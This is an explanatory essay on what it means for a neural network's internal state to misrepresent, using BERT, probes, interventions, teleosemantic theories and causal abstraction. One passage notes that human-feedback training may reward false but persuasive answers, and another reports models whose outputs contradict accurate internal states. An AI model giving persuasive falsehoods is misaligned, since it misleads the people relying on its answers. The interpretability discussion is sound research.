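# Misrepresentation as an explanation of failure in neural networks

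## What is a misrepresentation inside a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers that the previous layer produced. When the output is wrong, an engineer can always describe the failure as arithmetic, since every number and multiplication is open to inspection. Researchers often want to explain the failure by what the numbers in the middle layers stood for. They might explain it by a misrepresentation, an internal state that stood for something false about the input and that later layers used to compute the output. The idea comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, where it helps to explain the mistakes of animals and people.

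*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a small example using BERT, a 2018 language model that learned from a large body of text by filling in hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. Suppose engineers train BERT further to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They use the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced. It contains example sentences from the linguistics literature, with the original verdicts as labels wherever possible. A simple classifier takes numbers from BERT's last layer and gives a probability for each verdict. The system wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb.

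The suggestion has some appeal. "Waltzes" can be a verb, as in "she waltzes", and a sentence with "danced" and "waltzes" as two main verbs and nothing to join them would be ungrammatical, so a mistake about the word would explain the mistake about the sentence. But the case is hypothetical, and Harding expects the real explanation of any such error to be much more complex. She is interested in what would make the researcher's explanation true. BERT has hundreds of numbers for each word at each layer, none of them labelled "part of speech", so we need to define what it means for those numbers to mark a noun as a verb before we can check whether they did.

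### A network split in two

Harding starts by cutting the network at some chosen layer. Everything between the input and the cut is the upstream system, or encoder. For an input $s$ it produces an activation vector $h(s)$, a list of $d$ numbers. Everything after the cut is the downstream system, which turns the activation vector into the output:

$$s \;\longrightarrow\; h(s) \;\longrightarrow\; S(s)$$

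In this simplest case, the downstream system gets all its information about the sentence through the vector. But most real language models, including BERT, are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and let later layers draw on all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes these running vectors as a shared channel to which each layer adds its own contribution. An early layer's contribution can therefore survive to the end, or a later layer can alter it. Since the cut can go anywhere, "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" is shorthand for a claim about a particular place in the network, which the researcher would have to specify.

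The explanation also needs a property and a correct answer about which label applies to the input. Here the property is part of speech, with labels such as noun and verb. Harding assigns each input a true label distribution, which for "waltzes" puts probability 1 on noun and 0 on everything else. A distribution, unlike a single label, can also describe cases that the input does not settle, as in her other example. Given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", the language model GPT-3 names the patient as the one who is unwell, but when "she" is replaced with "he", it names the doctor. One hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Since the sentence leaves the doctor's gender open, a reasonable true distribution would give some probability to both male and female, and a state that marked the doctor as definitely male would be wrong because it ruled out female.

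The last requirement is a standard of success. Harding treats a task as a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For BERT, the inputs are the sentences of the corpus, and an output scores higher the more probability it places on the linguists' verdict. Harding stipulates the task, whereas fuller theories derive it from a task function, which is what training, selection or design has fitted the system to do.

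### Probes and interventions

To find out whether activation vectors carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector and predicts the label. For parts of speech they would run many sentences through BERT, store the vectors for individual words, pair each vector with the word's correct tag, and fit the probe to these pairs. BERT itself stays fixed throughout. A linear probe, the usual choice, computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and converts the sums into probabilities:

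$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h(s) + b)$$

The researchers then test the probe on examples it was not trained on. If it does well, the vectors contain information about part of speech that a simple classifier can extract.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons why a probe's success does not show that the network uses the property. The probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise, and later layers may never use the information the probe finds. A standard check for fitting noise is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Checks like this can't show whether later layers use the information, because the probe is not part of the network and those layers need not do what it does. A probe's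 failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

Showing that the network depends on the information takes an intervention. The researcher stops the computation at the cut, changes the activation vector, lets the downstream system run on the altered vector, and compares the outputs. One way to do this removes information. If a probe for a two-way property relies on the direction $w$, subtracting the vector's component along that direction leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

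$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w$$

Another method, activation patching, transplants part of the vector from one input into the computation for a different input. A third method adds a fixed vector to move the state in a chosen direction. If the output then changes as one would expect from a change in the property, that is evidence that the downstream system relies on it. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output is weaker evidence that the system does not rely on it, because the network may hold the same information in more than one place.

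To test this on the waltz sentence, the researcher would push the vector away from "verb" and towards "noun" without changing the other information it carries. If the researcher is right, the probability of "grammatical" should go up. The formal test needs careful conditions because one vector carries information about many properties at once, and a careless push will change several of them.

### Two senses of "representation"

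Machine-learning researchers would readily say that BERT has a representation of "waltzes", meaning only that it has a vector for it. In this loose sense, a representation is any internal encoding of the input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider this usage well suited to engineering, where people need to compare and manipulate internal states without first settling what those states are about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that "representation" now applies to any causal step between a network's input and its output, which makes it trivially true that networks have representations.

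The loose sense, in which representing something is just carrying information about it, also leaves no room for error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation", gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object that is on the right. A natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the scene as systematically as anyone else's and carry as much information about it, so in the loose sense nothing has gone wrong inside the wearer.

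BERT's case is the same. Suppose the vector for the plural noun "waltzes" resembles the vectors for verbs. Someone who looks only at correlations could reply that such vectors stand for "verbs, and also plural nouns that look like verbs", which would make the vector accurate. Landau and Keren trace the general difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who named it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, we cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state is a mistaken "dog" or a correct "dog or horse in poor light".

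The researcher's explanation of the BERT error therefore needs a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information about a property and that the system uses for that information when performing a task. Harding adopts this sense from philosophers of cognitive science. It supports explanatory claims such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". She finds it plausible that language models have representations in this sense, but she does not assume it. If they have none, the researcher's account of the waltz sentence is false.

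The stricter sense applies to subpersonal states, which are states of a component rather than of a thinker. It doesn't require BERT to believe that "waltzes" is a verb, or anything in BERT to be conscious. Yetman notes that the standard examples in cognitive science are things like feature detectors and the parse trees of sentences, which people have without being aware of them.

### Harding's three criteria

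Harding sets three criteria for a network's activations to represent a property.

The activations must bear information about the property. Strictly, the criterion applies to the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. A single vector on its own is just a list of numbers; it tells an observer something only against the background of how such vectors vary with the property over many inputs. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning the vector $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Z$:

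$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, $H(Z)$ is one bit. The vectors carry that whole bit if they always determine the word's part of speech, and none of it if they vary independently of part of speech.

The system must also use this information to perform the task. Part-of-speech information in BERT's vectors that does not affect its predictions does not meet this condition, however well a probe can recover it.

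Harding also requires that an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property, because people who study language models want to explain failures as well as successes, usually so that they can correct the failures. Roughly, a representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream system, working in its usual way, to process the input as though it had a label that it does not have. Baker and colleagues describe the same effect in a robot hand that closes when nothing is there. Some internal state has had the downstream effect that would have been appropriate if an object had been present.

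A small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how the criteria work together. A system receives two shapes and two faces, checks whether the shapes match and whether the facial expressions match, and combines the two results to give its answer. One internal variable tracks whether the expressions match. Normally it correlates perfectly with whether they do, and the system needs it to get the answer right. If both faces smile but an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the variable is wrong, and so is the final answer, unless the shape variable is also wrong. A trained network might make this kind of error without intervention. A pair that does not match might put it into the state that matching pairs normally produce, so that it returns the wrong label. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it natural to call this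 misrepresenting the pair as the same.

Harding calls her criteria building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, because rival theories of representation will fill them in differently and she wants a framework that all of them can use. But she allows experimenters in many settings to treat them as crudely necessary and sufficient. Some philosophers would drop one of the criteria. Yetman, for example, accepts close relatives of the first two but sees no need to require that misrepresentation be possible. The criteria also do not specify what determines a state's content, for instance what makes it represent cats rather than merely cat-shaped things, an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025).

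### Missing, incorrect and unused representations

A wrong verdict on the waltz sentence could arise inside BERT in several ways, including misrepresentation. The activations at the chosen layer may carry no information about part of speech, for this word or any other. This is a missing representation, not a false one. Alternatively, the activations may distinguish nouns from verbs in general, but the vector for this sentence may be of the kind that verbs normally produce, so the downstream system handles "waltzes" as a verb. This is the misrepresentation the researcher suspects. There may also be a failure of use, in which the vector correctly marks "waltzes" as a noun but the downstream system fails to use this information or uses it incorrectly. These cases need different remedies. Moving the vector towards "noun" should help if it misrepresents the word. It cannot help if the activations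 don't distinguish nouns from verbs, and it has nothing to correct if the vector already marks a noun.

Networks do sometimes fail to use a correct internal state. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on the internal states of six language models and their further-trained versions as the models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. The probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several of the models without further training gave answers that did not reflect it. Baker and colleagues count such misuse of a good internal state as another kind of misrepresentation. Reserving the term for errors in the state itself has the advantage of distinguishing them from errors in how the state is used.

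A claim of misrepresentation has to specify the layer as well as the property, because whether the error is in the representation or in the system that uses it can depend on which layer is examined. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes models that miscount the words in a repetitive list. The correct count is present from the first layer, but in the smaller models a block roughly nine-tenths of the way through overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. The activation vector is therefore correct before that block, and the error arises downstream, whereas after the block the vector already contains the wrong answer.

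## What makes an internal state incorrect?

Even if BERT's vector for "waltzes" resembles the vectors that verbs normally produce, we still need a reason to call it wrong rather than unusual. The earlier layers computed it with the same arithmetic they apply to every other word, and nothing in its numbers marks it as a mistake. A state can be incorrect only relative to some standard, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from.

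### Why correlation cannot supply error

The simplest proposal is that a state stands for whatever it carries information about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a minimal definition of such information. One thing's being in state $F$ carries information about another's being in state $G$ if it makes a difference to the probability of $G$:

$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

The number of rings in a tree trunk carries information about the tree's age in this sense, as smoke does about fire. Information of this kind cannot be false, which is why the disjunction problem arises. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen for people who study the insides of neural networks, gives the example of someone who sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse.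 On a purely informational theory, the state the cow triggers means "horse or cow at night", so it is correct. Anything else that triggered the state could be added to its meaning in the same way, so the state could never be incorrect.

Choosing the content that has the highest mutual information with a state makes the problem worse, because it selects the condition on which the state makes no mistakes. Suppose that 100 animals include 45 horses, 45 cows in daylight and 10 cows at night, and that a state is active for all the horses and all the cows at night. Learning whether the state is active removes about 0.62 bits of uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse. It removes all the uncertainty, about 0.99 bits, about whether the animal is either a horse or a cow at night, so this method would assign the state the second content.

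According to Wentworth, researchers may miss a network's real horse vector if they look for one that is active when, and only when, horses are present. If the network is sometimes wrong about horses, the real vector will fail this test, and the researchers may conclude that it responds to several unrelated things. A reader's comment on the dialogue points out that the opposite mistake is also possible. The network's own cat detector might not respond to raccoons, even though the researchers' tool for finding it has produced a vector that responds to both cats and raccoons.

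Requiring the system to also use the information is not enough, because a system that mistakes a cow for a horse uses its state exactly as it would if a horse were there. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore conclude in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that information and use together cannot explain how a state can be true or false.

Another commenter on the dialogue locates the error in the observer's predictions. Activating a horse state for a cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state means "horse or cow at night", but an observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. The commenter likes this account because it also covers mistakes that don't affect survival, such as taking a comet for a star.

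This account correctly treats the cow case as an error, but it assumes that the prediction has its own content. If the horse state might mean "horse or cow at night", then the state that predicts brown fur might mean "brown fur or whatever cows have". The account also barely applies to an image classifier that only outputs a label, because such a system makes no further prediction that could fail.

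### Task functions

Many philosophers hold that a state's function sets the standard for whether it is correct. A heart that has stopped is failing because it still has the function of pumping blood. Its function is to pump rather than to make a thumping noise because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Theories that extend this idea to representation are called teleosemantics, and Dretske, Millikan and Neander developed rival versions. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolution selected for detecting edges. When one of these neurons fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene.

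Shea builds his version on task functions, which are outcomes a system produces that meet two conditions. The first is that the system produces the outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel, for example, reaches a bird feeder from different starting points, in wind, and despite the guard on the pole. A ball that shakes itself constantly would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea excludes it because its shaking does not respond to anything.

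Something must also explain why the system tends to produce this outcome. Usually, the outcome's past effects have stabilised the tendency through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the individual organism alive. All three processes help explain why a mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden. Shea lists the processes individually because a looser rule, which counted any outcome that explains its own recurrence as a function, would include too many outcomes. Under that rule, a leaking gas hose would have the function of leaking if its gas poisoned everyone who came to mend it.

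Deliberate design can give a system a task function without stabilisation. Engineers could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, and it would have a task function even though feedback could never have stabilised that outcome. But a designed function depends on what the designer had in mind, so Shea does not use design to explain how content arises in the first place.

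The function of the whole system then sets a standard for the states inside it. Shea illustrates this with a device that moves along a line to a charging point at $T$. An internal register $r$ tracks the device's position $x$, a fixed value $t$ corresponds to the charging point, and the wheels turn according to the difference:

$$\delta = t - r$$

Suppose the charging point $T$ is at 10. Normally $r$ equals $x$, so $\delta$ falls to zero at 10 and the device stops there. If a fault adds 2 to the register, $\delta$ falls to zero when the device is at 8, so it stops too early. This is a failure because recharging at $T$ has kept the device running. The register's correlation with position explains the device's successes, and the device failed here because the register represented it as being at 10 when it was at 8.

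Suppose a network opens a stable door whenever its "horse" state is active, and was rewarded in training for letting horses in. The state may correlate better with "horse, or cow at night" than with "horse", but letting cows in contributed nothing to the success that training reinforced. The state's correlation with horses explains that success, so the state represents horses and is incorrect when a cow activates it at night.

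A further comment on the dialogue questions whether a system's history can make its response to a cow at night incorrect. If no cow ever appeared at night in that history, nothing selected against responding to one. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the response is a malfunction if later experience will remove it. Shea rejects such forward-looking functions because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some future circumstances, which would give a system far too many functions, and because a future benefit cannot explain why the system behaves as it does now. He can also reply that history discriminates more finely than the commenter allows. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. Similarly, admitting horse-shaped animals earned a reward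 only because the animals were horses.

### Which task does a language model perform?

Harding avoids much of this by stipulating the task, so that representations are correct or incorrect relative to whatever task the researcher has chosen. One reason she gives is that functions seem easier to identify in machine learning than in biology, since engineers train networks on an explicit objective. She also wants to set aside whether a language model's states are about the world independently of human interpretation. Even if they are, she argues, researchers still need a way to find out which features of the world they represent. However, two researchers who stipulate different tasks can then disagree about whether a state is wrong without either being mistaken about the network.

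Harding acknowledges that current language models make the choice harder than it first appears. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on another objective, such as giving answers that people prefer. A user may then prompt the model to do a task it wasn't specifically trained on, and may have a purpose that the prompt doesn't state.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a model is given a flat-earth pamphlet that breaks off at "The horizon proves that the earth is", and completes it with "flat". The usual loss for next-token prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the pamphlet continues with "flat", a model that gave this word a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while a model that expected "round" and gave "flat" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.00. By this measure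 "flat" is the right answer, although the sentence is false. Petersen says of a similar case that the model is "doing a good job predicting the next tokens". He compares the case to a false Wikipedia entry, which he thinks is false only because readers interpret it.

Whether "flat" is wrong can depend on which other standard is used. It is wrong by the standard of fine-tuning that rewarded accurate statements about the world. By the standard of the prompt, it is right if the task was to continue in the pamphleteer's voice and wrong if the task was to correct the passage. By the standard of what the user needs, it is wrong for a pupil who pastes in the passage to learn some astronomy, whatever the prompt said.

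None of this yet shows that an internal state is incorrect. The model may have completed the pamphlet using a state that accurately represents what its author would say, even if the completion misleads the pupil. The model may also have an accurate state about the shape of the earth that plays no part in the completion, much as Laubrock's models internally distinguished true from false statements but gave answers that did not reflect the distinction. A true completion can also come from a misrepresentation. A model that misrepresented the pamphlet as an astronomy textbook might complete the sentence with "round", which is true of the earth but is not what the pamphlet's author would say.

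Shea's conditions narrow the choice of task somewhat. Next-token prediction and the fine-tuning objective both qualify, because learning stabilised them. He allows one system to have conflicting task functions, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres without helping it survive. So a fine-tuned model can be judged by both standards. A user's private purpose does not qualify just because the user has it, since it neither shaped the network nor guided its design.

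The standard of correctness is less clear for tasks set in the prompt. The model takes up these tasks without any change to its weights, and Harding leaves open whether this "in-context learning" is a stabilising process at all. Each task could inherit its standard from a general capacity to follow prompts, if training gave the model one. Shea accepts inherited functions of this kind in animals, but he warns that a very general learning mechanism passes on only a very general function, such as tracking something useful. The function inherited in following a prompt would probably be just as vague, and might not settle whether a model that completes a pamphlet should track its author's opinions or the earth.

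An internal state can be wrong about the world, rather than about a text, only if the network's task depends on the world in some way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet this condition, particularly those fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the kinds they prefer. Harding describes them as holding that such tuning encourages models to perform "world-involving" tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think richer data would be enough by itself. They argue that a hypothetical network trained to predict complete recordings of people's lifelong sensory input and movements would not have states that refer to the world just because it predicted successfully. They also do not claim that a language model understands anything or has a conception of truth.

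Human feedback is an imperfect source for a standard of truth, because people reward what they believe to be true. When raters are well informed, they approve of true answers. When they are not, training may reward false but persuasive answers as well as true ones. The disjunction problem then arises again for the function itself, which could be to produce true answers or to produce answers that are either true or persuasive. A defender of the standard can reply that raters approve of persuasive falsehoods only because they believe them, so the process still selects for truth. This reply is more convincing when raters check the answers than when they judge by tone.

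### Systems without a history

If functions depend on history, a system without a history should have no functions, and none of its states could be wrong. In the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The difficulty, as Landau and Keren explain, is that the duplicate has the same internal organisation as the original, yet on classical teleosemantics its states lack content because evolution did not shape them.

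Shea accepts this consequence for simple systems, though not necessarily for conscious thought, and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. He imagines that lightning creates two monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At the moment of creation, he says, nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong. Once they start to interact with the world, only the first monkey's reaching brings it food, which helps keep it alive and reinforces the behaviour. That monkey's reaching has then acquired a function, even though evolution played no part.

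Landau and Keren point out that a trained language model has a history of this kind, so its lack of biological evolution need not be an obstacle. But the thought experiment raises an awkward problem for anyone who studies networks. If two networks had identical weights, but one came from training and the other from a random number generator, every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Yet on a historical theory, only the trained network could misrepresent anything. Wentworth accepts that researchers who follow such a theory have to examine what training selected for as well as what the finished network does. Harding's stipulated task avoids this problem because both networks are judged by the same measure.

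### Errors that a system can detect

Some philosophers think that a system's history does not determine whether its internal states are incorrect. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) describes an objection by the philosopher Mark Bickhard. He argues that the past episodes that gave a frog's fly detector its function lie outside the frog, so they cannot affect what the frog does now, and only an outside observer could compare the detector's present activity with them. Shea uses internal components to explain how a system reaches its goal, and history, in the form of past stabilisation, to explain why the system has those components.

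Bickhard proposes instead that a state is supposed to indicate something only to the extent that the system can detect when the state is wrong. If you mistake a rope for a snake, you expect it to be able to move and bite, and you can discover your mistake when it does neither. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that an ordinary feed-forward network, in which information flows only from input to output, does not represent anything in this sense. Suppose such a network classifies faces by age and labels a young face with painted wrinkles as old. They argue that the network made no mistake from its own perspective, because it may only have learned to detect wrinkles, and there were wrinkles in the picture.

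In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) proposes that a state's content is whatever learning from prediction errors is likely to make it better at indicating, given the animal's environment. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it registers a prediction error and revises the cluster of features that triggers its duck state, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. Such revisions are likely to make the state better at indicating ducks, so it can be about ducks while it still responds to decoys.

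Buckner argues that this is not circular. The animal can notice the error without already knowing that the state was about ducks, because it compares only its present expectations with its present input. Not every revision is an improvement, since a bad one will tend to produce further errors. Unlike the commenter who appealed to future selection, Buckner relies on a learning mechanism that the animal already has.

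A frog that keeps snapping at pellets despite repeated chances to learn that they are not flies has no contents of this kind, although Buckner allows that it may have simpler ones. A language model is harder to classify. Pre-training compares its predictions with the actual next token and uses the errors to change its weights, much as the theory requires. But these corrections primarily make the model better at predicting text, and more accurate about the world only to the extent that the text reflects it. They also end when training does. A model with fixed weights can retract a false statement in one conversation and make the same mistake in the next, so it is closer to the frog than to the animal with the decoy.

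The grammaticality classifier raises another problem, since BERT was fine-tuned to match linguists' verdicts. Buckner sets such supervised systems aside because a person supplies the standard of correctness that a theory of content should explain. This counts against using BERT to show how content arises in nature, but it matters less to an engineer, who is happy to take the linguists' verdicts as the standard. Buckner's theory is also mainly about the contents of whole agents, whereas a claim about BERT's vector for "waltzes" concerns one part of a system.

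### When the exact description contains the error

The disjunction problem returns in a more technical form when researchers describe a network by the algorithm it implements. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation by comparing interventions. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if there is a suitable translation $\tau$ from the network's numbers to the algorithm's variables, and a matching $\omega$ between interventions on the two, such that

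$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in the relevant set. In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm.

Recall the network that has to say whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether these results agree. Suppose its state for the faces is right except when a frown comes before a smile:

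| Faces | Do they match? | Network's state | Simple algorithm | Messier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smile, smile | yes | same | same | same |
| frown, frown | yes | same | same | same |
| smile, frown | no | different | different | different |
| frown, smile | no | same | different | same |

According to the simple algorithm, the network misrepresents the last pair, but it implements that algorithm only approximately. It exactly implements the messier algorithm, whose variable means "the same, or a frown followed by a smile", and by that description its state is correct in every row. To say that the network made an error, a researcher must prefer the less accurate description, as Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge. The theory can be extended to cover approximate implementation, but that extension does not by itself explain why an approximation should be the better explanation.

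They suggest several reasons for preferring the simple algorithm, including its simplicity. Some appeal to simplicity seems unavoidable, because accuracy alone rules out almost no algorithms. They discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which shows that if researchers may use translations of any complexity, a large enough network with correct outputs and roughly invertible layers implements every algorithm for its task. Countless other algorithms therefore fit the network as exactly as the messier one does, and a researcher who prefers the messier one to them is already relying on something besides accuracy. But simplicity gives less reason to choose between the two algorithms in the table. The messier algorithm is the simple one with an exception, and a researcher who adopts the simple one still has to record that exception as an error, so the two accounts are about equally long.

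Simpler algorithms should also be more useful for prediction. Suppose we replace the faces with arrows that point up or down. Using the simple algorithm, we can predict that a network able to tell the arrows apart will judge correctly whether they match. An exception about frowns and smiles doesn't help us predict how the network will handle arrows. Huang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that such predictions are possible. They found that locating causal variables inside language models helped to predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

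This ground works well for isolated errors but badly for systematic ones. If the network also calls a down arrow followed by an up arrow "the same", then an algorithm with a general exception for such pairs will predict its behaviour better than the simple algorithm does. If prediction were the only test, the state would then count as correct. Yet engineers most want to find and repair regular mistakes, and it would be odd to count these as correct because they are predictable.

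The simplicity and predictive success of an algorithm also don't explain why a departure from it is a mistake. Buckner points out that if an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would count this against their theory rather than say that the electron had made a mistake. Likewise, a description of a network can be simple and useful in the way a physical law is, so an exception to it need not be a mistake by the network.

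The remaining ground, error correction, can explain the difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that if a larger system treats the network's wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, the simple algorithm is an ideal towards which the network is being pulled. Training pulls the face-matching network this way if the labels are right, since every "same" for a frown and a smile adds to its loss. After training, the account has to rely either on the network's history, which brings it close to Shea's, or on whatever users and developers do about the network's mistakes. The ideal also depends on the labels, since training would have pulled the network towards the messier algorithm if the people who labelled the data had consistently marked a frown followed by a smile as "the same".

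For BERT, the simple algorithm sorts words into nouns and verbs. The messier one has a category for both verbs and plural nouns that look like verbs, so it never mislabels "waltzes". Fine-tuning penalised BERT for rejecting sentences that the linguists accepted. If classifying such nouns as nouns would have lowered that penalty, training was pushing BERT towards the simple algorithm, and that history is a reason to call the vector wrong. If the messier category did just as well on the training sentences, fine-tuning provides no such reason, and the researcher has to rely on BERT's earlier training or on a stipulated task.

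## How does an incorrect representation differ from degraded performance?

Engineers usually learn that a network has gone wrong from a bad score, which measures its output. An incorrect representation is a state inside the network that may cause the bad output. For example, if BERT rejects sentences that linguists accept, its accuracy on the corpus falls, and one possible reason is that a vector some layers before the output wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. Harding expects an incorrect state to worsen the output "typically – though not always". According to Shea, a system can misrepresent something and still perform its task function, and it can also fail when all its representations are correct.

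### Four combinations of state and output

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that compares shapes and faces and can produce all four combinations. The network answers "yes" if its two comparisons have the same result and "no" otherwise. Suppose the input is two diamonds and two smiling faces. Both pairs match, so the right answer is "yes", and the internal state for the faces should be "same".

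| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Face state correct ("same") | The shape state is also "same", so the network answers "yes". | The shape state is wrongly "different", so the network answers "no". |
| Face state incorrect ("different") | The shape state is also wrongly "different". The results agree, so the network answers "yes". | The shape state is correctly "same", so the network answers "no". |

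When both states are wrong, the errors cancel and the network gives the right answer. Its error rate therefore depends on how often the two states are wrong together. If each state is wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, then both are wrong on 1% of inputs, and the network gives a wrong answer on the 18% where exactly one is wrong. Suppose instead that all the errors come from blurred images, which always make both states wrong. Each state is still wrong on 10% of inputs, but the network never gives a wrong answer. It would, however, give a wrong answer on an image with blurred faces and sharp shapes.

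An incorrect state can also be harmless because the output doesn't depend on it for that input. Harding discusses BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us". To prefer "waves" to "wave", BERT needs information about whether the subject is singular. Suppose the nearby word "children" causes it to mark the subject as plural. It will then tend to choose "wave", which is wrong. But if the sentence starts with "Yesterday", the right word is "waved" for one man or several, so the same internal error doesn't make the answer wrong.

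Whether an output counts as worse also depends on the measure. If the error about "waltzes" lowered BERT's probability for "grammatical" from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict would still be right, so accuracy would not change, but the logarithmic loss, $-\log_2 p$, would rise from 0.07 bits to 0.74.

Shea points out that behaviour can also fail despite correct representations if something goes wrong in carrying it out or if the environment is unfavourable. A language model can get a poor score by chance. Suppose a story reports the toss of a fair coin and the model has to predict "heads" or "tails". A model that correctly represents the coin as fair gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit however the coin lands. A model that wrongly represents the coin as loaded might give "heads" a probability of 0.99. If the coin lands heads, its loss is only 0.014 bits, so the model with the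 incorrect representation gets the better score. Over many tosses, however, its average loss is 3.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for the correct model.

An incorrect representation can be part of a policy that works well in the long run. Baker and colleagues note that some animals may benefit from detecting predators that aren't there, because fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than failing to flee. If missing a predator is 20 times as harmful as a needless escape, fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 21. An animal that enters its "predator" state at every rustle with a 10% chance of being a predator will be wrong nine times out of ten, but it will do better than an animal that ignores such rustles. Engineers produce the same bias when they penalise a network more for missing a tumour than for a false alarm.

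Shea counts an animal's false alarms as misrepresentations, even though the animal is working just as it evolved to. On Shea's account, the animal's internal state represents whatever condition made its response beneficial. Fleeing helped only when a predator was there, so the state represents a predator and is false when there is none.

A network that produces good output can also have an internal defect that is not an error. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that each generate one picture, such as a skull. In one network, the internal representation of the skull is visibly symmetrical. Conventional training usually produces a network with separate but entangled pathways for the two sides, which researchers can see when they change its weights. The duplication is wasteful and may matter if someone modifies the network, but neither pathway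 needs to contain anything false about the skull.

### Uncertainty and error

A vector can fail to mark "waltzes" as a noun in two ways: it can leave the part of speech open, or it can mark the word as a verb. To tell these apart, suppose that a probe converts the vector into a probability for each label, and that it interprets the vector as the later layers do. Entropy measures how undecided the probe's reading $g$ is:

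$$H(g) = -\sum_z g(z)\log_2 g(z)$$

With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and zero when one of them has all the probability. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the reading is from the true distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g) = \sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{g(z)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, g)$ is the average extra surprise for someone who relies on $g$ when the true distribution is $p$, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Since "waltzes" is definitely a noun here, the formula reduces to $-\log_2 g(\text{noun})$.

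| Probability of noun | Probability of verb | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.014 |

Harding uses negative entropy to measure how much information a single vector bears relative to a probe. Suppose the word is a noun. By this measure, a vector for which the probe assigns 99% to "verb" is as informative as one for which it assigns 99% to "noun", though only the first is wrong. She points out that the measure is independent of the truth because it is meant to capture only how certain the probe's prediction is.

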